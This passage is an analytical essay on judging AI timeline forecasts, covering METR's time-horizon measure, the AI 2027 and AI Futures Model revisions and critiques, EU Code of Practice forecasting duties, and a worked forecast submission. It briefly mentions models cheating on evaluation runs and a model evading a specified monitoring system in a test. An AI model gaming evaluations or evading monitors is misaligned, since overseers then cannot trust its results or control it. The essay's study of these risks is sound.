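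| Measurer and source | METR's public tracker, as it stands on 31 March 2028 |
| Models | Any model on public release by 31 December 2027 |
| No measurement | A reading of "above the suite's range" counts as a hit if the range extends to 40 hours. Otherwise the forecast is void |

If a forecast names an old task suite, METR may stop using that suite before the deadline, leaving no result to score the forecast against. Allowing any later suite avoids this problem, but the quantity being forecast may then change. A forecaster could accept a later suite only if METR has run several of the same models on both, and state beforehand how to convert the result.

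The last row of the table is easy to overlook. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the tracker, warns that measurements may come some time after a model's release and that METR may skip some models. Voiding the forecast whenever a measurement is missing would tend to remove the years of fastest progress from the record, because a suite runs out of hard tasks when models are strongest. Forecasters who had expected slow progress would then look more accurate than they were.

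## A stated model with changing parameters: the AI 2027 and AI Futures timelines

METR's time horizon was the main input to the most fully documented forecast of when AI will take over programming. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. In this scenario an AI company automates its coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. The group supported the scenario with a simulation and released the code. It has since built a more elaborate simulation, the AI Futures Model, and revised the forecast in April and August 2026.

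The year in the title of *AI 2027* was earlier than either modeller's median. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) called 2027 one of the most likely single years. After allowing for factors outside their models, Lifland had a median of 2030 and Jurkovic 2028. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch had a median of 2033.

### The milestone

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. A company with this AI system could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

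Since December 2025 the group has forecast a somewhat easier milestone, the "automated coder". It arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) makes this more exact by requiring that the system, if dropped into the present day, be as productive on its own as the company's human coders are without AI.

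An outside judge would struggle to check either definition. No company has to choose between its engineers and its AI, and a company that could do without its engineers might keep them anyway. A judge could ask the managers which they would give up, but they would be guessing about a situation they had never faced, and they have an interest in the product.

### How the model reaches a date

The simpler of the two methods from April 2025 extends METR's trend. It needs five main inputs:

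1. the current time horizon at 80% success, which was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet;
2. the doubling time, which the modellers put at 4.5 months;
3. whether doublings speed up, slow down or stay constant;
4. the horizon a superhuman coder needs, which was ten years of human work for Lifland and a month and a half for Jurkovic;
5. how much AI speeds up AI research along the way.

A horizon that grows from *h* to *H* doubles *n* = log₂(*H*/*h*) times, which takes *d* × *n* months if the doubling time stays at *d* months. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is

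*d* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The table applies these formulas from March 2025, leaving out the fifth input and a few months' adjustment for cost and speed.

| Horizon required | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | August 2027 | Late 2028 | Early 2031 |
| 10 years of work | April 2028 | April 2031 | Early 2039 |

Lifland gave accelerating and constant doublings a 45% chance each, and slowing ones 10%. The fifth input brought the dates forward by raising the simulated rate of progress as AI did more of the research. With this feedback and Lifland's median inputs, the model gave September 2028 for constant doublings and January 2027 for accelerating ones.

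Most of these numbers came from judgement. Lifland's 80% range for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years, because he was unsure how METR's tidy tasks compare with real work.

The second method starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. It then adds time for seven remaining gaps, such as handling very large programs and working without automatic feedback. At the 2024 rate of progress, the forecasters' median estimates for the gaps total about 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. These differences largely explain why the same method gave them medians of 2027, 2028 and 2032.

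Lifland disclosed how he arrived at his estimates. For the feedback gap, he made three guesses, had OpenAI's o3-mini combine them, and accepted the result because it seemed roughly right. His median for that gap was six months, while FutureSearch's was 18 months. A panel could follow both lines of reasoning and still have no good way to choose between them.

### The critique of June 2025

A computational physicist who writes as "titotal" examined the code, which was only about 300 lines long. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), titotal argued that the fitted curves had little support and that the results were insensitive to inputs that should matter.

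The accelerating curve has both faults. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings takes less than 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total. The curve therefore reaches any horizon, even a million years, by December 2028. The starting point also hardly matters. If the best AI of March 2025 could have managed only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, the date for Lifland's ten-year requirement would be less than four months later, compared with more than two years later if the doubling time were constant. METR's measurements therefore give the forecast little support, because it depends so little on what AI can do today.

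The modellers had two reasons to expect acceleration. For people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. An AI that outperformed people at every length of task might also have no upper limit to its horizon. But Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that the second argument may fail under METR's definition, because the horizon stays finite as long as the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, no matter how badly people do on the same tasks.

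Lifland replied that anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also assume a lower chance of acceleration, because the case for acceleration is stronger at long horizons. That is reasonable, but it means users can't change the two assumptions independently. In a revision dated 7 May 2025, he had already replaced the fixed chance of acceleration with one that rises as the horizon grows, and had corrected the treatment of diminishing returns to research. He credited both changes to another critic, Peter Johnson. With the revision, the first method's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. titotal had written most of the critique before seeing the revision, and thought most of the objections still stood.

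The modellers also agreed that a graph they had posted on Twitter did not show a typical run of the simulation. They dropped an argument for acceleration based on the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it, and accepted that the second method might be better without RE-Bench. They still defended fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores. This required guessing the maximum score, but they thought that was better than not fitting a curve.

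Other readers of the code and the critique were divided. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier trial of the simulation with the chance of acceleration set to about zero, because the curve looked suspicious. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* objects that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit with past data. The objection has some merit, since nobody has data on the automation of an entire profession. But when data cannot determine which curve to use, the date mostly reflects the modellers' opinion, even though it is computed with 300 lines of code.

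### Five years later, mostly without new data

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 still extends METR's trend, but against "effective compute", which combines computing power with software efficiency, instead of the calendar. The trend can therefore slow if companies buy chips more slowly, or speed up as AI takes over research. With Lifland's median inputs and accelerating doublings, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

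| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |
| Revised inputs, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |

Only 0.6 of the five years came from new measurements, which showed METR's 80% horizon growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. Nearly all the rest came from modelling the problem differently.

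Part of the first delay came from correcting a programming error. Suppose AI makes software research 1.1 times as fast today, and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the modellers intended research to be 1.87 times as fast, but their code made it 3.06 times as fast. This error alone made the second method's median about nine months too early. The group disclosed the error eight months after publication.

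METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the new model and uses eight in its own. It also reports that changing one of the 33, which controls whether doublings get easier, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The new model's forecast can therefore still depend heavily on the question about acceleration that titotal had pressed.

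### Which revisions are legitimate

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast the other way. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update used METR's new task suite and added newly measured models, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. All of these changes came from an outside source that anyone can consult, although part of the shift reflected METR's change of scale.

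Another reason Kokotajlo gave was that he had reduced the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). At four months per doubling, it accounts for roughly six months, or about a third of the change in his median, and somewhat less if doublings accelerate.

He kept the definition of the automated coder but changed his view of how METR's scale relates to it. Experience with a strong model is relevant to that view, but he had no rule for converting his impression into years. Opus 4.6 had also lengthened the measured trend, so he may have counted the same evidence twice. A forecaster who can lower the requirement at will could also keep the same date after a year of disappointing measurements.

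Jackson's standards for earthquake forecasts allow probabilities to change under a rule fixed beforehand. Kokotajlo partly met this standard in December 2025 by listing evidence that would change his timeline. Steady or faster growth on benchmarks would shorten it, as would a fourfold rise in AI revenue in 2026, while a doubling of revenue or less would lengthen it. He also said that good data on how much AI speeds up coding might lead him to rebuild the model around that data. He didn't say how much his timeline would change in each case, but the list makes it harder to explain every result as favourable.

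In the same post, he mentioned private information that pointed to shorter timelines and said he expected his next revision to be in that direction, but he left his median unchanged. A forecaster who can foresee the direction of a revision should usually make at least part of it immediately. Nobody else can check the evidence while it stays private.

The switch from "superhuman coder" to "automated coder" changed the event being forecast. New evidence can justify a new forecast for a new target, but the old forecast must still be scored against its original target. The group has kept the 2025 figures online and dated its later notes, so a judge could score both forecasts. Brady, by contrast, treated each new date for his predicted Peruvian earthquake as a replacement for the last.

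The condition attached to the forecast has changed too. The 2025 version assumed no large catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown and no major supply disruption. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said that their forecasts apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that they had been unclear about this. Their supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for other slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were assuming no such slowdowns.

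The difference could be substantial. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's forecasters say they added about a year, mainly for government intervention, geopolitical crises and companies that stumble or have other priorities. The condition also has no stated limits, whereas the M8 alarm for California could continue past its first end date only under a rule. In almost any year, some lawsuit, regulation or safety review will delay an AI company, and a defender of the forecast could blame a missed date on that delay.

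### Replacing the horizon with uplift

The August update gives most weight to a different measure, "coding uplift", which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. The update criticizes the time horizon because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, and because people disagree strongly about whether the trend will accelerate. Kokotajlo had also worried in December that METR would largely give up measuring horizons by 2027.

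The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now *u*, has to reach *U*, and uplift minus one doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. The table counts from mid-August 2026 and changes one input at a time.

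| Inputs | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 10 months | Early 2030 |

The required level matters much less than it did for the horizon, which is an improvement. The other two inputs matter more, and the evidence for them is poor. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an uplift of 4.

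The doubling-time estimate starts from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is a median from staff selected from among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the second is a geometric mean. Some of the rise could therefore come from asking different people and averaging differently. Taken literally, the surveys imply a doubling about every two months. The estimate was lengthened to 3.5 months because the model in the second survey was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues.

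One reader of the update asked why a productivity gain of any size would make a company willing to fire its programmers. A tool that makes every engineer 20 times as productive may still produce nothing without one. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, which is a large part of what a sceptic would dispute.

The group now uses three methods, based on uplift, revenue and the time horizon. They give similar dates, which the group finds somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs, but Lifland had already seen the results of the simple uplift formula when he set his own uplift inputs.

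The AI Futures Project had planned to publish a timeline update every quarter, but by 24 November 2026 it had posted no further update on its blog.

### The authors' grades for themselves

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the scenario with what happened. It gives each quantitative prediction a pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted. OpenAI's valuation shows roughly how this works. It was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The scenario had valuations reaching $500 billion by June, but OpenAI didn't reach that level until October. Progress that was supposed to take two months took about six, so the pace was about a third.

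They averaged the results within categories, then across categories, and got 58 to 66%, depending on the kind of average. Their summary figure was 65%. They did not average the 15 predictions individually, which would have given 75 or 84%, because seven were about computing power and they did not want one subject to dominate.

To turn a pace into a date, they stretched the time between publication and the start of 2027:

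date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

The formula puts the automation of coding in about August 2027 at a pace of 75%, late 2027 at 65%, and early 2028 at 60%. It assumes that the pace stays constant. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the date for 65% moved to mid-2028.

In August the authors put the pace at 70 to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The figure rose from 65% partly because they had removed older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of the clearest early misses was the mid-2025 score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The scenario had AI reaching 85%, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

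Some grades also depend on the authors' own estimates. Uplift scored far lower than the other measures, partly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of early-2025 uplift. In February, METR's 80% horizon was growing at 104% of the pace of a central run of the 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph the authors had posted by mistake. Averages can also hide opposite results. One of the graders explained on Second Thoughts that a score of 80% combined revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with valuation, which was behind.

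Still, few forecasters publish their errors in this much detail. The August update calls public awareness of AI the scenario's biggest error and says the Chinese government has apparently not consolidated the country's AI projects as predicted. The authors kept public awareness in the average, although one of them thought that it had little to do with the speed of AI progress and that leaving it out would have produced an earlier date.

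### The checklist applied

| Item | What the group provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Target event | A definition of the automated coder | A test that an outsider could run |
| Place | The leading AI company, including its unreleased systems | Access to them |
| Start and end dates | Probabilities by stated years | Limits on the "technically feasible" condition |
| Probability | A distribution from each named author | Nothing important |
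| Baseline | Comparisons with simpler extrapolations | A probability gain over one of them |
| Method | Public code and adjustable inputs | Fixed parameters, or a rule for changing them |
| Resolution and record | Dated versions and published grades | An independent judge |

A panel could accept the forecast as a serious attempt at a testable forecast, and would have far more to examine than NEPEC had from Brady or Browning. It would have less reason to endorse a particular year, because Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were still two years apart in April despite shared code, data and long discussions. When a reader of the August update asked which milestones would settle the difference, Lifland and colleagues agreed that the lack of convergence was concerning but named no milestones.

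### What would count against it

Waiting for the automated coder to arrive is a slow way to test these forecasts. In August the third author, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance that it would arrive by January 2030. If a sceptic gives 10% and it has not arrived by then, the result favours the sceptic by 0.9 / 0.4, or only about two to one. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come in 2085 or later.

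The original scenario can be checked sooner, at the end of 2026. A central run of the 2025 model at the scenario's speed gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by then. METR's longest 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes in May. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of the year, a tenth of the model's figure. The scenario also puts the leading company's annualised revenue at $55 billion by then. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so at least one was already near or above $55 billion. A 12-hour horizon would be strong evidence against the scenario's pace, but weaker evidence against the current forecasts, which already assume slower progress.

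Measuring uplift would be a better test of the current version. Kokotajlo's medians imply an uplift of about six by August 2027. If a well-run trial then found an uplift of only three, uplift minus one would have doubled once in twelve months instead of every five months, and the same formula would put the automated coder in late 2030. The group has not committed to any such threshold. The test would also need a better measure than staff surveys, since METR's first randomised trial, which used early-2025 tools, found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI.

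## What a review of AI forecasts would look like

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts by choice and grades them itself. Some AI developers have now promised, by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, to make their own forecasts and send them to a regulator. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for companies with the most advanced models, and the drafters assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

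### What the EU asks developers to forecast

Each signatory writes a "Framework" that divides every major risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires measurable tiers, including at least one that the company's current model has not reached. For each risk, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. Every signatory must make at least four of these dated forecasts, because four risks always need tiers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

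Under the chapter, the estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions" and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The company must justify them, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". Because ranges and distributions are optional, a company could apparently give a single date with no probability, as long as it justified the date.

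Companies also choose their own tiers, which can be quite definite. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. The AI research tier is less definite. A model reaches it by completing realistic eight-hour machine learning projects half the time, or by more than doubling the speed of researchers. As the surveys of coding uplift show, two honest judges could easily disagree about whether a model meets the second condition.

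The code doesn't require a baseline or a fixed method, but it creates a good record. Companies must reassess their Frameworks at least once a year, and every update needs a version number, a date, and an explanation of what changed and why. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, receives each version unredacted within five business days. Such a record would have made Brian Brady's successive dates for Peru much easier to judge. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, which could include the dates.

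None of the chapter's commitments specifies how the AI Office should judge the estimates or compare them with what happened. Under one recital, the office will treat information about future developments as "subject to change". The rule on safety margins comes closest to considering a track record. The margins must allow for weaknesses in a company's risk assessments, and one example given is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a company that took this seriously would record how accurate its own forecasts turned out to be.

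At the third meeting of their joint taskforce with the AI Office, in March 2026, the signatories discussed forecasting and considered combining different companies' estimates into a view of the whole industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. That would work only if the companies forecast the same event. Suppose one company sets its next tier at an eight-hour time horizon and another at 32 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, their dates will be eight months apart even if they agree about everything, and the average of the two dates will not be a forecast of either event. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) does not list forecasting among the subjects of the fourth meeting, in July.

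### Official bodies that could review forecasts

The EU already has a panel with suitable members. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes a group of up to 60 people, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms. They advise the AI Office on how to evaluate models and which models pose systemic risks, and they can formally alert it to a dangerous one. Their listed tasks don't include reviewing forecasts, but the AI Office could probably ask them to, since they have a general duty to support enforcement and the estimates are part of what signatories promise.

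The United Nations General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as documenting scientific consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. According to the United Nations, the panel may also write briefs on particular issues, but it covers only non-military AI. It could therefore publish a brief on how widely experts disagree about timelines, but it could not advise a government to act on a forecast, which is half of what NEPEC does. The International AI Safety Report, a review of research chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also summarises evidence for governments without recommending policies.

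U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) orders the Pentagon to set up a committee by 1 April 2026 to study advanced AI. The committee must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. But the committee's members are senior defence officials rather than independent scientists, and its authority ends on 31 December 2027, so it could not check a forecast with a later deadline.

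None of these bodies has NEPEC's job of examining a particular forecast and advising an authority on whether to act. The chairs of the group that drafted the EU chapter complained that at the AI Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier", and asked for a foresight unit staffed by people with strong technical records. The unit would follow trends in AI, but would need further instructions to judge other people's forecasts. The AI Office has since done some of this scanning. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Office gave the Act's Advisory Forum a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

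### A worked submission

Suppose that a panel did exist, and a forecaster sent it a claim about METR's 80% time horizon. The longest one METR had reported by 8 May 2026 was 3.1 hours. The end of 2027 is 19.8 months after that date, so with a constant doubling time of *d* months the horizon would reach

3.1 hours × 2^(19.8/*d*)

The projected horizon is about 95 hours if it doubles every four months and 22 hours if it doubles every seven. A threshold of 32 hours separates the two trends. To reach it in time, the horizon has to double at least once every 5.9 months.

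The forecaster doesn't know the doubling time, and so gives a median of 4.5 months with an 80% range of 3 to 6.75. Both ends of the range differ from the median by a factor of 1.5. If the logarithm of the doubling time follows a normal distribution, the probability that it is 5.9 months or less is

Φ(ln(5.9/4.5) / 0.316) = 80%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.316 is the standard deviation that the range implies (ln 1.5 divided by 1.28). For the baseline, the forecaster uses the same spread around a median of seven months, which gives 29%.

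| Item | What the forecaster submits |
|---|---|
| Target event | An 80% time horizon of at least 32 hours, by METR's central estimate, on the suite METR introduced in November 2026 |
| Place | Any model that its developer has released to users outside the company |
| Start and end dates | Release between 1 January and 31 December 2027, Greenwich time |
| Probability | 80% |
| Baseline | 29%, from a seven-month doubling time |
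| Method | The formulas above, with the median and range fixed on registration |
| Cheating | Runs with detected cheating count as failures |
| Resolution | METR's public tracker, as it stands on 31 March 2028 |
| If METR gives only a lower bound, or no figure | A lower bound of 32 hours or more counts as a hit. Otherwise, a separate test of 12 tasks decides |
| Score and record | The log score, compared with the baseline's, and a list of all the forecaster's earlier AI forecasts |

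The separate test is a backup in case the suite runs out of hard tasks. An independent evaluator would give the strongest model 12 tasks that each take a skilled person about 32 hours, and at least nine successes would count as a hit. By the binomial formula, a model that completes 80% of such tasks on average would pass 79% of the time, and one that completes half would pass 7%. Skilled people would need about 384 hours to do all the tasks once, so someone would have to commission the test long before the deadline.

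### Questions the panel would ask

The panel would probably check the starting value first. METR measured the 3.1 hours on its earlier suite, but the submission names the newer one. If the same model scored above about 4.5 hours on the newer suite, even the seven-month trend would pass 32 hours by the deadline, and the threshold would no longer separate the two trends. The forecaster therefore has to redo the calculation with a value from the newer suite and, if necessary, choose a different threshold before registering the forecast.

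A panel member might also ask why the calculation starts in May 2026. By the beginning of 2027, the horizon would already have reached about 12 hours on the four-month trend and just under seven hours on the seven-month trend. Any newer measurement would therefore be evidence about the doubling time, and a forecaster who knew of one and left it out would be withholding relevant evidence.

The panel would have the most trouble choosing a baseline. The seven-month doubling time comes from the trend since 2019, but METR's trend since 2023, for the 50% horizon, has a doubling time of 4.3 months. Using 4.3 months as the baseline median raises the baseline probability from 29% to 84% and lowers the probability gain from 2.8 to slightly less than one. A hit would then be evidence that the recent trend had continued, but it would not show that the forecaster knew anything beyond the trend. The panel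 should record both baselines before the test begins, because once the result is known, each side will prefer the baseline that supports its case.

The 4.5 months is the forecaster's judgement, and the panel could ask for a trial on past data. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon in February 2025, the forecaster's settings would have given a median of 6.3 hours a year later, with an 80% range of 3.4 to 16 hours. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is inside that range. This rules out a gross error, but the forecaster already knew that result when choosing the settings.

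The panel would also ask whether the 80% allows for new laws, chip shortages or developers deciding to slow down. The submission has no conditions, so the forecast would miss if a pause kept the horizon below 32 hours. That makes it stricter than the AI Futures Project's conditional forecasts.

A panel could accept the submission as fit for testing. To address its credibility, the panel might publish its own range, as William Ellsworth did for the M8 alarm. Here the range would be 29% to 84%, with the assumption behind each end stated. The panel would also have to remind the public that a 32-hour horizon does not mean AI can do four days of anyone's job. As with Florida's hurricane models, approval should apply only to the version the panel examined.

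### Forecasting without a long-run rate

One argument is that an AI panel can't calculate a baseline from past events, as an earthquake panel does, because it has no stable rate to work from. There are no past arrivals of AGI to count, and the pace of AI progress depends on money, computing power and new ideas, all of which can change quickly.

For a quantity measured regularly, such as the time horizon, a trend can replace the rate. The choice of trend makes a large difference, as the worked submission shows, but earthquake rates are also uncertain. Ellsworth's highest rate for California was nearly four times his lowest, and the council still learned something from his calculation.

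The objection is much stronger for an event that has never happened. One simple baseline for such events is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the rule puts its chance of happening in the next *m* years at

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

AI research became a field in 1956, 70 years ago. Assuming AGI has not already arrived, which some people dispute, the rule gives a chance of 10/81, or 12%, for the next ten years. But someone could just as reasonably start counting in 2012, when neural networks began to win image recognition contests. That gives 10/25, or 40%.

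A forecast of 40% for AGI within ten years is therefore either more than three times the baseline or equal to it, depending on which baseline the panel uses. A panel could still decide whether the forecast was specific enough to test and whether the forecaster's reasons supported the number. But without an agreed baseline, it couldn't measure how much those reasons had added.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

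Unlike an earthquake forecast, a forecast about AI can affect the event it predicts. A company might train its models on tasks like METR's because a well-known forecast has made the time horizon a target. A government might restrict AI in response to an alarming forecast and so prevent the predicted event. Under the EU code, the company making the forecast also has some control over the event, because it can speed up or delay a model.

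A forecaster can allow for other people's reactions in the probability. Suppose that an event has an 80% chance if nobody reacts to the forecast. There is a 30% chance that a government will react, and its action would cut the probability to 20%. The overall probability is

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

The forecaster should state 62%, and a judge can score it in the usual way. This works as long as the forecaster has some idea of how people will react to the forecast. If the panel only wants to test a method, it can also keep the forecast confidential until its window closes, much as Keilis-Borok's team did before the San Simeon earthquake. Confidentiality limits the forecast's influence on events but also prevents it from warning anyone.

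Neither remedy deals with a company that forecasts its own products. A low estimate of risk in the coming year may suit the company's plans for a new model, and the company could delay a release by a few weeks to make its forecast come true. The panel could ask outsiders to forecast the same tier for the same company, then publish the difference between the two forecasts. The company's estimate might be more accurate, since it knows its own plans, but a large gap would give the panel a reason to ask for the company's evidence.

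### Data in the hands of developers

Anyone can download an earthquake catalogue, but the best evidence about future AI models is inside the companies building them. A panel without that evidence would know less than the people whose forecasts it was reviewing.

The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models itself. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, and one set covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The EU's scientific panel can ask for such a request if a third of its members agree, though artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that the AI Office may refuse. According to its *Call for participants*, the European Commission has also been consulting experts on "embedded evaluations" of the most advanced models.

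Reviewers would need to understand the data as well as have access to it. The European Commission requires the panel's experts to be independent of every AI provider. This prevents a conflict of interest but excludes most people who work with unreleased models. As a compromise, NEPEC's early charter let USGS employees join the council but not chair it. In an AI review, company researchers could perhaps answer questions and check facts without voting.

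A panel that relied on confidential data would also have to ask the public to trust its verdict. It could at least vote in public, as Florida's commission does, and publish old estimates in full once they were no longer commercially sensitive. A company's 2026 forecast of what its models would do in 2027 will probably be of little use to competitors by 2029, but the public could still use it to judge how well the company had forecast.

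Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by choosing events that outsiders can measure. The submission about METR's horizon needs no secret data for either the forecast or the resolution. Forecasts about automated research inside a company need such data, and a panel without access to it should decline to judge them.

### Scoring an event that happens once

AI first passing a 32-hour horizon is a single event, so its outcome can't show whether an 80% forecast was right. A judge can still compare the forecast with the baseline.

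| Result | Log score, 80% forecast | Log score, 29% baseline | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon reaches 32 hours | −0.22 | −1.24 | 2.8 to one for the forecast |
| Horizon falls short | −1.61 | −0.34 | 3.5 to one for the baseline |

This is weak evidence in either direction. The forecaster can make the test more informative by using the same formula to give probabilities for several thresholds.

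| Horizon by the end of 2027 | Forecast | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| At least 16 hours | 97% | 71% |
| At least 32 hours | 80% | 29% |
| At least 64 hours | 51% | 8% |
| At least 128 hours | 26% | 2% |

The forecast would now beat the baseline by about 12 to one if the horizon were above 128 hours, and lose by about 11 to one if it were below 16 hours. The judge would learn less from a result in between. One measurement settles all four forecasts, so they are not independent, but the judge no longer has to treat a horizon of 33 hours and one of 300 as the same result.

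A panel can also combine forecasts of different events. If the drafters of the EU code were right about the number of companies, signatories will produce at least 20 to 60 estimates and must review them every year. Five or six independent forecasts as bold as this one would on average be enough for odds of 20 to one, but the companies' estimates are far from independent, because faster progress across the industry would make most of them too late at once. Even so, a few years of estimates would show whether companies tend to expect higher tiers too early or too late, and an official could correct for that. Nobody can do this yet, because the code does not require companies to give probabilities or use common tiers.

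Some forecasts are about disasters, such as people permanently losing control of an AI system, and no panel would want to wait to see whether they come true. It can test only forecasts of the steps that would come first, as Florida's reviewers test the parts of a hurricane model. For example, it might ask forecasters for the probability that a model will evade a specified monitoring system in a test by a given date. Forecasters who did well on such questions would deserve more attention when they forecast the disaster itself, though they could still be wrong about it.

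### Warnings that come without numbers

An engineer who sees a model behave in an alarming way may have no idea how likely it is to cause harm, or when. If a panel returned the engineer's warning because it had no date or probability, other engineers might not report similar behavior. Requiring precise forecasts could also reward false precision, since anyone can invent a number to meet the requirement.

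This is a good reason not to make the checklist a condition for considering a warning. Earthquake panels don't use it that way. California's council, for example, will discuss a possible precursor even if no one has made a prediction. The EU's scientific panel can already issue warnings about AI through a separate route. These alerts need a majority vote, a justification and the relevant facts, but a probability isn't among the listed requirements. The drafters of the code also recommended that the AI Office open a channel for whistleblowers.

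A panel can also help turn a vague warning into a forecast. Its staff could meet with the engineer, as Updike did with Keilis-Borok, and ask what would have to happen, and by when, for the concern to prove justified. If they couldn't arrive at an answer, the warning would still be a reason to investigate, but the engineer could not later count it as a successful forecast because it hadn't specified an outcome and a date.

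### Preparing for a forecast that nobody has certified

When a panel declines to certify a forecast, it is saying that the evidence does not support the stated probability. Officials can easily take this to mean that the event won't happen or that they need do nothing about it. Whether to prepare is a different question, and the answer depends on costs as well as the probability. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking, on average, when the probability of the event exceeds

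*C* / *L*

Suppose that better security for a company's models costs €20 million and would prevent a theft that does €1 billion in damage, and that the theft will happen if AI passes the 32-hour threshold before the security is in place. The precaution is worth taking at any probability above 2%. The forecaster's 80% and the slow baseline's 29% are both above that, so the company should go ahead without waiting for the panel to choose between them. If the only effective precaution were to withdraw a product at a cost of €500 million, the probability would have to exceed 50%. The decision would then depend on which forecast the panel accepted, and a careful review would be worth the time.

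California's foreshock plan follows the same reasoning. The EU code also partly separates preparation from the forecast. Companies must describe the safeguards for each tier in advance, whatever date they give for reaching that tier. A recital in the European Commission's text invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess.

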